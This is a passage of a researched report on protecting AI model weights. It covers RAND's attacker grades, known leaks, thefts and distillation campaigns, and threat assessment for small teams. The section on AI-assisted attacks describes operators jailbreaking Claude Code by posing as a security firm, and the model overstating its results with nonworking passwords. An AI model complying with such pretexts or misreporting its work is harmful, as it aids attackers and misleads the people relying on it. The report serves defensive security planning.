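A ninth row, military takeover, fits the same description, though only at OC5 and with a score of just 2. A developer preparing only for criminals can reasonably spend little on defending against any of these, but one that expects a state can't, and experience with ordinary cybercrime won't have prepared its security team for them. RAND found that even some senior security experts didn't know about certain tools that states use, or assumed those tools couldn't work.

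### What states have that criminals lack

A state can spread the cost of a tool over many operations. RAND gives an illustrative price of $500,000 to buy or develop an attack on the Chrome browser, which is half the total budget of an OC3 operation. A state that used the tool in 50 operations would pay $10,000 for each, which is within the budget of a lone professional at OC2. Each use risks exposing the flaw to the software's maker, who can then fix it, and this limits the saving. But a 2017 RAND study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its public disclosure by someone else.

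The cost of breaking into a system depends on what the attacker already has, so a single figure such as "$5 million" can be misleading. That figure may be right for an attacker who starts from nothing, but a state that already has the tools could attack one more target for a small fraction of it.

As well as finding or buying zero-days, states can require others to report them. Lahav and Nevo describe a Chinese law that requires anyone with a presence in China to report newly discovered flaws quickly to the government. The government passes these to its own hackers, who get more flaws this way than any single organisation could find by itself.

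Legal cover changes which attacks an adversary is willing to try. A criminal who bribes an engineer or breaks into an office risks prison, whereas an intelligence officer acting on orders has the state's protection, at least at home. RAND's scores reflect willingness as well as ability, so this protection probably explains some of the difference between OC3 and OC4. States can also intercept communications on a scale that criminals can't match, because they may have access to the internet's main cables and exchanges. A developer can't fix weaknesses in cables it doesn't control, so it can only encrypt what it sends through them.

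OC4 and OC5 operations also employ people other than hackers, who may include recruiters of human agents and specialists in physical break-ins. If a project's network is well defended, they may approach an employee instead. An OC5 operation can take years, which is long enough to place a promising graduate in a junior job and wait for a promotion. This explains why planting a candidate scores 1 for a syndicate but 5 for a top-priority state operation.

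Finally, states may know about kinds of attack that nobody has published. Lahav and Nevo give the example of eavesdropping on the electromagnetic radiation that computing equipment gives off. Van Eck showed publicly in 1985 that this could reveal information inside a machine, but several governments had been doing it since the Second World War. Lahav and Nevo infer that states probably have comparable secrets today. One old example can't show how large states' lead is now, and far more people outside government study computer security than did in 1985. Still, RAND assumes that its list of attacks is incomplete, and a developer would be unwise to assume otherwise.

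### How repeated attempts add up

Each of these scores covers a single operation, but a valuable target should expect more than one. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 attempts and a 5% chance of success for each, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

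SL4 requires a system to stop "most" standard state operations. A system that stopped 95% of them would qualify, but it would probably still lose its weights if states made 20 independent attempts. To keep the risk of theft over 20 attempts below 10%, it would have to stop about 99.5% of them.

The calculation also shows a weakness in how RAND assigned countermeasures. As a rule, RAND adds a countermeasure against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose matching attacker grade scores above 1 for that vector. A vector with a 15% chance of success per attempt scores only 1, so the rule adds no countermeasure against it at that level. Yet 20 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The problem is most serious at the lower grades, where attackers are numerous and attempts cost little. RAND adjusted its lists after consulting experts further, which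 may have closed some of these gaps.

Real attempts are seldom fully independent, however. Suppose the 5% figure is the chance that a company has a particular vulnerability, which any attacker can exploit. Twenty attempts on the same company then have only a 5% chance of producing a breach, since they all depend on the same vulnerability. One attempt on each of 20 such companies still has a 64% chance of breaching at least one. A single developer may therefore be safer than the simple sum suggests, but the industry as a whole is not. Attackers can also learn from a failed attempt, which raises the risk of the next one, and defenders who notice it can fix the weakness it revealed.

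A threat model should therefore include a rough number of attempts as well as a grade. RAND's scale gives the same label to three OC4 operations in a decade and to 20 a year, though these are very different threats.

### What a single scale leaves out

RAND acknowledges that its scale is a simplification. Attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access, but the scale combines these into a single ranking in which each grade has every ability of the grades below it. Insiders fit this ranking badly. A senior researcher may be able to reach the weights more easily than 100 foreign intelligence officers can, but may not know how to find a zero-day. Because the OC3 scores use the most capable actor for each attack vector, together they describe an adversary with both the researcher's access and a criminal gang's tools. Such an adversary could exist if the gang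 bribed the researcher, but it is more capable than the OC3 attackers most projects will face.

The definitions don't include motive. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that attackers at the lower grades usually want money or amusement, while states may want commercial secrets or to take out another country's electrical grid. RAND's scores apply to an attacker who has already decided to steal model weights, so each project has to judge whether anyone would try and how much they would spend. A country capable of OC5 operations may never give a particular start-up more than an hour of an analyst's time.

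The scale's defenders value it as a common language. General security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, which RAND thinks reasonable when a company is risking mainly its own money. This approach works less well when a theft could harm the public, because two developers may both call themselves secure and mean different things. With numbered levels, as Lahav and Nevo argue, a policymaker without technical training can tell a developer that it is at SL3 and ought to reach SL5. A project can keep this advantage by using the number and also recording what it omits. Its threat model might say "OC3: a departing engineer who can read the training code and is angry about pay", which is more useful than "OC3" alone.

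Experts also agree least about the most capable adversaries, where the stakes are highest. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 operations could do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Their views on protection ranged from believing that the SL3 benchmark would stop every adversary to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split over advanced physical measures, such as shielding rooms to keep signals from leaking. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the intelligence veterans have seen evidence they can't share or are recommending what their former employers did.

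Most of the 32 experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. A published score therefore doesn't mean that all 32 endorsed it, and a score that nobody challenged may be based in good part on RAND's own tentative figure. For the top two grades, it makes sense to treat a one-point difference as noise.

Nevo considers the estimates for OC1 and OC2 very reliable because amateur and opportunistic attacks are common and often discovered. The best state operations are rare and the attackers work hard to hide them, so known cases understate what states can do and how often they do it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND tried to correct for this by accepting expert testimony about secret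 cases, but readers can't check that testimony, and it could be exaggerated.

RAND's analysis of states mostly assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights unnoticed, but for some projects the most capable adversary is their own government. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations. RAND scores an armed break-in at only 2 for OC4, but that figure can hardly apply to a security service that controls the local police. Such a government also has little need for secrecy, since it may be able to demand the weights openly. SL5 is particularly difficult for these projects because RAND expects developers to need help from the national security community to reach it, and a project that accepts that help has to trust the government that provides it.

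## Checking the grades against recorded attacks and leaks

RAND's scores are expert estimates of what would work against an average technology company. Journalists, courts, governments and developers have described enough real losses to compare with those estimates. Most of the known cases took little skill, and in several the person responsible already had permission to use the asset.

### Models that leaked through partners

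In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of Llama, a family of four language models, to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies quickly spread across the internet, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports. The link could have come from an approved researcher or from someone who had got around the approval process, which a Meta spokesperson said some people had tried to do. Meta defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness.

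The models were small enough to copy easily. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, these fill about 130 gigabytes, which takes around 17 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. A five-terabyte frontier model would take 11 hours. In a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised the "seemingly minimal protections" on the release and asked how many researchers had received the weights. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread.

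A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024. It appeared on 4chan under the name Miqu, and The Decoder reports that in most early tests by users it matched or beat Mistral's best open model. Some users suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose. According to VentureBeat, chief executive Arthur Mensch said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model built on Meta's freely available Llama 2. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a file. A watermark may discourage a leaker who knows about it, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

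Anthropic kept tighter control of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The Next Web reports that the company withheld the model from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Selected organisations could use it for defensive work under Project Glasswing. But according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a small group in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement, using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group kept using the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking.

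Bloomberg broke the story two weeks after the group gained access, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, never had the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the access by closing an account, whereas Meta and Mistral could not recall their files.

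Cal-CSIC (2026), California's cybersecurity centre, says Project Glasswing manages the risk of misuse by restricting the model to secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls. The group got in through one of those environments. Each partner brings its own staff and contractors, whom the developer didn't hire, so a programme that approves only a few organisations can still give many people access.

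### An engineer who copied files for a year

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and developed software for its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the March 2024 charges against him. According to the charges, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He allegedly changed the format of the material first, which got it past Google's leak-detection software. In December 2023 another employee allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it seem he was at work while he was in China.

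Prosecutors showed at trial that Ding took more than 2,000 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists their contents: the design of Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The list doesn't include model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

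In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stand. The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as The Standard explains, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding "no indication" that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

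On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

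Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He still took thousands of pages from Google, one of the world's best-resourced technology companies. This supports RAND's decision to put insiders in the same grade as criminal syndicates, since Ding's access made up for his lack of skill. Google found and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but by then Ding had the documents.

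### Outsiders who went after OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the company's latest technologies from an online forum where employees discussed them. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to two people cited in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report. The report doesn't cover how the hacker got in.

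OpenAI executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They knew of no link to a foreign state and assumed the hacker was acting privately. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) also reports that the company didn't alert the FBI or other law enforcement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024.

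In 2024 SweetSpecter, a group that OpenAI suspected of being based in China, also targeted the company. The group posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed staff asking for customer support. The attachments contained malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data. OpenAI's existing controls blocked the emails before they reached employees' work accounts, according to *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024). China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks.

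If SweetSpecter works for a state, it may have much better tools than deceptive emails. But an expensive tool loses value each time someone uses it, so even a capable group has good reason to try emails first. A developer that stops the emails therefore learns little about how it would fare against a serious effort by the same group.

### Copying a model by questioning it

An adversary can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the developer's network. As a customer, it can collect the model's answers to many requests and train another model on them, which is called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly extracted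 billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

The agencies report that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among their staff, and spread requests over many providers so that none would notice the pattern. The companies got around American developers' regional restrictions by using intermediaries to hide where the requests came from. DeepSeek mainly wanted reasoning and specialised skills such as legal work. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5. MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its own software development, and tried to convince it that it was a MiniMax product.

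The advisory calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones. The agencies object to companies that get around restrictions and break the terms of use to copy a competitor. They also call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

NSA, CISA and FBI go further and infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of these companies' development work, not a supplement to it. We can't tell from the number of tokens whether they are right. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems, use far less data, so a few billion well-chosen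 tokens could make a great difference there.

Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. It dates DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, so the accusation can be right only if it also covers later versions of R1 and V3. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. The main accusation may still be right, but these problems are a reason for caution about exactly who copied what. The agencies also think the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, but they don't claim that it ordered them.

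Guarding the weights does not stop distillation, because the developer sells the answers that the other company wants. The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. However, an honest customer who came under suspicion would then get a worse product without knowing it. Distillation also works only on models that the other company can use, and the company has to start again when a better model comes out.

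### How much capacity the cases needed

The grades in the table are approximate. RAND grades every insider as OC3, so the table makes leaks through partners look more advanced than they were.

| Case | What the adversary relied on | What the adversary got | Approximate grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messaging, 2023 | Break-in by a suspected lone hacker | Discussions of model designs | OC2 or lower, if OpenAI was right about the hacker |
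| OpenAI emails, 2024 | Deceptive messages | Nothing | Method open to OC1, though the group may be capable of more |
| Llama, 2023 | Access meant for approved researchers | Weights | Probably an insider, with no hacking needed |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's access | Weights of an old model | Insider, with no hacking needed |
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee's access | Over 2,000 pages on AI infrastructure | Insider |
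| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's access | Use of the model | Insider |
| Distillation, 2024–26 | Customer accounts and intermediaries | Some of the models' abilities | About OC3 by cost |

Four of the seven cases depended on access that a developer had granted, and two more used means that a single person could afford. Distillation took more organisation but probably not much money. Claude Sonnet 4 launched at $15 per million output tokens, so 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, well within the OC3 limit of $1 million. Otherwise, RAND's scale fits distillation poorly because it describes people who break in to take the weights, not customers who misuse a service.

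Adding the incidents at xAI, ByteDance and Mercor and the poisoning of DeepSeek's training data brings the total to 11. Insiders reportedly did the tampering at xAI and ByteDance, and one person planted the text that poisoned DeepSeek's data. The attackers reached Mercor through open-source software, a route open even to amateurs. None of the 11 cases clearly needed the resources of an OC4 operation.

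None of these cases is known to involve someone copying weights from a developer's own protected machines. The two sets of weights that leaked had already been given to outsiders by the developer. Written know-how got out of both OpenAI and Google, which fits RAND's view that insights are harder to guard than weights.

The Mythos case suggests caution about RAND's scores for attacks through vendors with access to information. RAND gave these attacks a 1 for amateurs and a 2 for OC3, which means at most a 40% chance of success. A few members of an online forum managed something close to such an attack within a day. RAND was scoring progress towards the weights, which the group didn't get, so its estimate may still be right for theft of the weights. A project worried about who can use its model should assume that the risk from vendors is higher.

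### Whether AI moves small groups up the scale

If an AI system can do some of the work of skilled attackers, a small group might mount an attack that used to require a large group.

Attackers' use of AI has changed quickly. In the October 2024 report that disclosed the SweetSpecter emails, OpenAI said it had closed accounts of groups linked to Iran and China. Fiegerman reports that the groups had used AI for help with coding, research and other tasks. People still ran the operations then and used the models as assistants.

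In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which these roles were largely reversed. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got the model to cooperate by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per operation.

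If AI does 80% of the work, one person can do the work of five, or of ten if AI does 90%. An OC2 operation has one person and an OC3 operation has up to ten, so by headcount alone, that much help would take a lone professional most or all of the way from OC2 to OC3.

The campaign is weaker evidence for that than it first appears. Anthropic judged that the attackers already worked for a state, so Claude saved them labour but did not raise them from a lower grade. They got into only a few of their targets. Claude also overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to test its account.

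By April 2026 a developer considered the hacking ability of its model, Mythos Preview, serious enough to keep it off the market. The Next Web reports that the model had shown this ability in tests while working autonomously. Test results don't prove what criminals will achieve with a model, since real targets have security staff who may notice and respond. But an autonomous model could do work that a small group lacks the staff for, and the forum members' quick success makes it hard to assume that such models will stay with approved users.

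Help from AI probably raises some of RAND's scores much more than others. RAND scored finding and using zero-days at 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, and a model that finds software flaws could close much of that gap. The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 between the same grades, but a model can't give a lone hacker the money or contacts to bribe an engineer. It also can't provide a wiretap on a main internet cable or protection from arrest. AI seems more likely to lift amateurs and lone professionals towards OC3 in technical attacks than to give a gang the abilities of an intelligence service. A cautious project might add a point to RAND's 2024 scores for technical attacks at OC1 and OC2 and leave the scores for bribery and physical access unchanged.

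Defenders gain from the same abilities. Project Glasswing let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defensive work before it was on general sale, so that they could look for flaws in their systems before attackers had anything similar. Defenders also have the advantage of knowing their own code and being free to test it for as long as they like. Anthropic said its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign.

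Releasing a software fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Organisations that install the fix at once become safer, but those that wait for months may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. AI can make such delays more dangerous by shortening the time between a fix and the first attack.

Being better at finding software flaws would also have done little to prevent most of the cases in the table. Mistral's customer and Google's engineer didn't need a software flaw. AI might have helped by detecting that an employee was uploading hundreds of confidential files, but only if the company was willing to monitor its staff that closely.

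### Attacks that never become public

Most of the known attacks are simple, partly because simple attacks are easier to discover. Whoever leaked Llama and Mistral's model posted them on a public message board. Someone gave Bloomberg a live demonstration of the forum's access to Mythos Preview. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would not post it publicly or demonstrate its access to reporters, because it would lose some of the benefit if the developer found out.

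Even failures and clumsy thefts can take a long time to become public. The press first reported the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI fifteen months after the company told its staff about it. Ding was charged almost two years after his first upload. Some thefts from 2025 and 2026 have therefore probably not come to light yet, whoever committed them.

OpenAI's decision also shows that a developer can know about a theft and not disclose it. Its executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and the same reasoning would apply to any theft of only weights or research notes. Developers have commercial reasons to think this way, since news of a breach worries customers and investors.

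The absence of publicly known thefts of AI models by states is little evidence that none have happened. Suppose each successful theft by a top intelligence service has a 10% chance of becoming public within a few years. If there had been ten such thefts, the chance that none had become public would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 28 thefts, it would still be just over 5%. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, and 10% may be too high for the best operations.

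The absence of reported thefts, though, is not evidence that states have succeeded. The distillation campaigns are slight evidence that they haven't, because a company that already had the weights of the best American models would have less reason to buy subscriptions in bulk and send millions of requests through intermediaries. But a state might steal weights without sharing them with its companies, and companies would still want data from each new model.

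Attribution is uncertain even in known cases. OpenAI's executives thought the 2023 hacker was acting alone because they knew of no foreign ties, but a competent intelligence service would have hidden such ties. In Ding's case, prosecutors alleged a connection with the Chinese state, and the judge found that they hadn't proved it. A project that sorts past cases by adversary may grade some too high and others too low.

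Insider thefts also go unnoticed. A researcher who changes jobs and remembers how a training method works leaves no upload to find, so the four cases of misused access in the table are probably a small fraction of the total. Six of the seven known cases in the table involve large, famous American developers, which have security teams to detect thefts and attract reporters who want to write about them. A start-up with five employees may have neither a security team nor press attention, and could lose its best work without finding out.

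## Assessing the threat to a small or early-stage organisation

A team of ten can learn little about its own risk from cases that mostly involve OpenAI, Google and Meta. It has to judge that risk from what it holds, who would want that, and who knows about it. *Secure Innovation* (2023) is a free booklet by two British agencies, the National Protective Security Authority (part of MI5) and the National Cyber Security Centre, for founders of young technology firms. It advises them to prioritise risks by considering their company's goals, its most critical assets, the threats to those assets, and the likelihood and consequences of each threat.

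Most founders can describe their goals and assets without much trouble. Likelihood is harder, and the booklet offers no method for estimating it.

### Being chosen and being robbed

A team can estimate its expected yearly loss from one kind of adversary by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = chance of being chosen × chance that the attack then succeeds × size of the loss

The Art of Service's *Likelihood and Impact Determination* explains that NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) also separates the chance that an adversary starts an attack from the chance that the attack does harm. The first depends on the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, and the second depends on the organisation's weaknesses.

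Founders can confuse how easily an attacker could break into their company with how likely one is to try. One founder might learn that an intelligence service could break in within a week and conclude that it probably will. Another might reason that no intelligence service has heard of the company and conclude that its passwords are good enough.

*How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, describes a method from MITRE, an American research organisation, for matching an organisation's security to its adversary's capability, intent and targeting. It notes that many adversaries rank at different levels on these three measures. For a small AI team, the usual case is probably a state with enormous capability but no particular interest in the team.

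RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Far more organisations than that are worth spying on, so a team's rank among possible targets matters. Suppose a state runs 120 such operations a year and aims six of them at AI organisations. If it chose at random among 600 organisations, each would have a 1% chance of being attacked. A real intelligence service would go after the most valuable ones, so it would probably attack the organisation ranked fourth and leave the one ranked 300th alone.

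A team should therefore ask how many other organisations have a better version of what it has. A company that ranks 300th overall may still rank first for one thing, such as a method of running models on an unusual chip made by a particular country.

A low rank among a state's targets protects a team less if the team is easy to steal from. A state doesn't need an OC4 operation to get into a company whose staff share one password. By RAND's budget ceilings, one OC4 operation costs as much as 1,000 OC2 operations, so a state can afford to try many minor targets. Several states may also be choosing targets at once. If three states each have an independent 1% chance of picking the team in a given year, the chance that at least one does so within five years is about 14%.

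AI may also be reducing the human effort each attempt takes, so attackers may now try targets that weren't previously worth an analyst's time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for developers, reports that attackers who probed its systems in May 2026 made heavy use of AI agents to search for flaws.

Published statistics on attacks are a poor guide to how likely a small organisation is to be targeted. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*, the security company CrowdStrike traced more than 58% of targeted state-backed break-ins at technology firms to groups linked to China. That share helps a team guess which state might attack, but estimating the likelihood of an attack also requires knowing how many intrusions there were and how many companies escaped.

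### A procedure for one day

A team of five to fifty people can make a first assessment in about six and a half hours. Three to five of them are enough, provided they include someone who runs the computers, someone who knows the research, and someone who deals with customers and investors. The times below are only a guide.

| Question | Time | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| What does the team hold that others can't get elsewhere? | 90 minutes | Up to ten assets, where the copies are, and a rough loss for each |
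| Who would want it? | 60 minutes | The likeliest thief and the most capable plausible thief, with their RAND grades |
| Who knows the team has it? | 45 minutes | People, organisations and public traces |
| Is the team a way into a larger partner? | 90 minutes | Every partner's data, passwords and models that the team can reach |
| What would change these answers? | 30 minutes | Events, and a person to watch for each |
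| How likely and how costly is each threat? | 75 minutes | A low and a high estimate for each number in the formula |

Many assets that owners consider precious are not hard to get elsewhere. The team can check this by estimating the cost of a thief's cheapest legal alternative. If a rival could get the same result by downloading a public model and paying a consultant $50,000, the asset is worth at most about $50,000 to that rival.

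METR's classification of information is a useful starting point for a team that works with AI developers. The least sensitive class is published data. The second covers unpublished results about public models, and the passwords and keys that give access to those models. The third covers private models and their outputs. The fourth and most sensitive covers partners' confidential information, such as training processes and release dates. METR tightly controls the last two classes so that researchers can handle everything else with little friction.

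The written classification of data can be wrong, however. One METR database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included data from sensitive ones. The team should open a few folders during the day to check what they contain.

When listing who would want an asset, the team should say what each thief would do with it. NPSA and NCSC name states, competitors and criminals, and suggest that a state may want technology so it can catch up, gain a military advantage or repress its own people. The team should add its own staff, former staff and anyone with a grudge to this list. If, for example, the company makes invoice-sorting software and nobody on the team can describe how a foreign army would use it, the team should estimate that threat as close to zero.

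A small AI company also has paid access to other companies' models, and almost any criminal can use that access. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key that METR used for public models and ran up about $600,000 of usage in three weeks. METR didn't notice because it was accustomed to heavy use, and it received no bill because the developer had provided the credits for free.

More people usually learn about an asset than the team expects, including customers, suppliers, former employees, rejected investors, and people who saw a talk or a job advertisement. METR suspects that the March attacker found its researcher's exposed machine by searching newly registered websites for words connected with AI. An attacker can do this without having heard of METR, so being little known does not protect an organisation from this kind of search.

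### When the team is a way into a partner

A small organisation can be worth a capable adversary's effort even if it has very little of its own to steal. Evaluators, data suppliers and contractors may have access to a large developer's unreleased models or confidential plans. An attacker who can't get past the developer's defences may find the smaller organisation easier to breach, as the incidents at Mercor and at an Anthropic contractor suggest. CrowdStrike likewise lists access to downstream customers among the likely motives for China-linked intrusions.

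The hackers who attacked METR in May 2026 seem to have had a motive of this kind. METR received a tip that they appeared to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, scanned newly launched services and sent deceptive messages to staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished results, including some from sensitive models. The attackers tested that entry point in passing, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported it.

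METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident, and calls both near-misses. This is METR's own account, and METR has the most to lose from a worse finding, though an outside security firm validated the findings on the March theft. Few organisations of any size publish this much about their failures.

A team in this position should estimate the loss from the partner's point of view. An evaluator with an annual budget of $5 million could expose an asset that the developer who lent it values at $500 million. The team's rank as a target also depends on the partner's rank and on how many other organisations have the same access. If a developer shares an unreleased model with four outside testers, a thief who wants that model can target any of five organisations and will probably start with the one that has the weakest security.

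The most useful step is often to ask the partner which RAND security level (SL) it plans for and whether it expects the team to match that. A developer that protects its weights at SL3 should want to know if a contractor with similar access is at SL1. The team can also ask the partner to share less. For example, an evaluator that needs only a model's answers to test questions shouldn't accept a description of how the developer trained the model.

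### Investors, new staff and travel

Britain shares its guidance campaign with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The five countries' agencies published common principles in October 2023. They launched the joint campaign a year later, according to *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. Each country has its own version of the advice, according to *Secure Innovation* from NZSIS, New Zealand's security service.

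The American version, ODNI's *Secure Innovation*, lists seven routes to a young company's assets: insiders, hacking, physical access, international travel, investment, foreign laws and suppliers. Investment, hiring and travel deserve special attention from a small team because they look like signs of success.

An investor may ask for technical details before paying. NPSA and NCSC describe a British engineering company that agreed to a takeover by an overseas investor, then provided training and revealed technology in return for part of the price. Two years later the investor still hadn't completed the deal. By then the company had lost its licence to make military equipment for Western countries because of its links with the investor, and it was facing insolvency.

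ODNI suggests asking where an investor's money comes from, whether a foreign government could force the investor to share data, and what the company would lose if the deal fell through. It warns that a confidentiality agreement may deter some people and help after a loss, but is unlikely to stop someone determined to steal. A start-up can limit the damage by showing results first and methods only near the end of the negotiations, though a serious investor may not pay much for a method the start-up won't explain.

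Hiring changes the assessment because a founder can't know the thirtieth employee as well as the third. NPSA and NCSC recommend more thorough checks for roles with more access, including those held by temporary staff and contractors. InsiderPH's *CrowdStrike sees AI innovation driving new wave of cyber espionage* (2026) reports that North Korean operatives use AI-enhanced identities to get remote IT jobs at technology companies. Start-ups that hire people they have only met on video are obvious targets. NPSA and NCSC also list nationality as a possible check, but it can't show whether someone would steal, and a team that relies on it may turn away good candidates and break discrimination law.

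ODNI's main point about travel is that hostile services can operate more easily abroad than in the United States. It also notes that Chinese law lets intelligence agencies compel organisations and individuals to help them, and that Russia's security service can secretly monitor communications in the country. A small team should ask what a traveller's laptop and accounts give access to, which in a company of six may be everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that coworking spaces, homes and conference venues have weaker physical security than a controlled office, and many start-ups have no other workplace.

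The official cases show how losses happen, but they are weak evidence of how often small firms suffer them. The booklet's other examples include an attempt to bribe a Tesla employee and the theft of software from an American semiconductor company, which lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value. Neither company was a start-up. The agencies may know of secret cases that would support their concern, but they also have a reason to make founders pay attention.

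Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan* describes a free official British tool for technology organisations of up to 50 people. The tool takes five to ten minutes and turns the answers to 25 questions into a list of actions. A team could complete it before the one-day assessment. The British government is also paying part of the cost of expert reviews for up to 500 early-stage companies, according to NPSA and NCSC's official page, *Secure Innovation*.

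### How LessWrong judged its own risk

A small team runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI researchers. The day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one of the site's administrators published *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. The post covers most of the questions in the procedure and shows how a reasonable team's answers can still provoke disagreement.

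The administrator explains that the team works like an early-stage start-up and often chooses speed over security. A breach could expose private messages, unpublished drafts, voting records, email addresses and some users' locations. The administrator still judges that the site is "not a high-value target" because it doesn't hold the kind of data that criminals collect in bulk, and expects that a thief would most likely search the database with a program for passwords, cryptocurrency keys and access keys for AI models, and ignore the rest. The team had no immediate plans to change anything, and asked users to keep highly sensitive information off the site.

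One commenter called this too complacent, because some users later take important jobs and nobody can reverse a leak. The commenter proposed that the site delete private messages after a year of inactivity, once it had emailed users a copy. Others objected that people value their old conversations. A member of the team put the chance that someone would publish everyone's messages below 5%, partly because doing so would be legally risky and not very rewarding.

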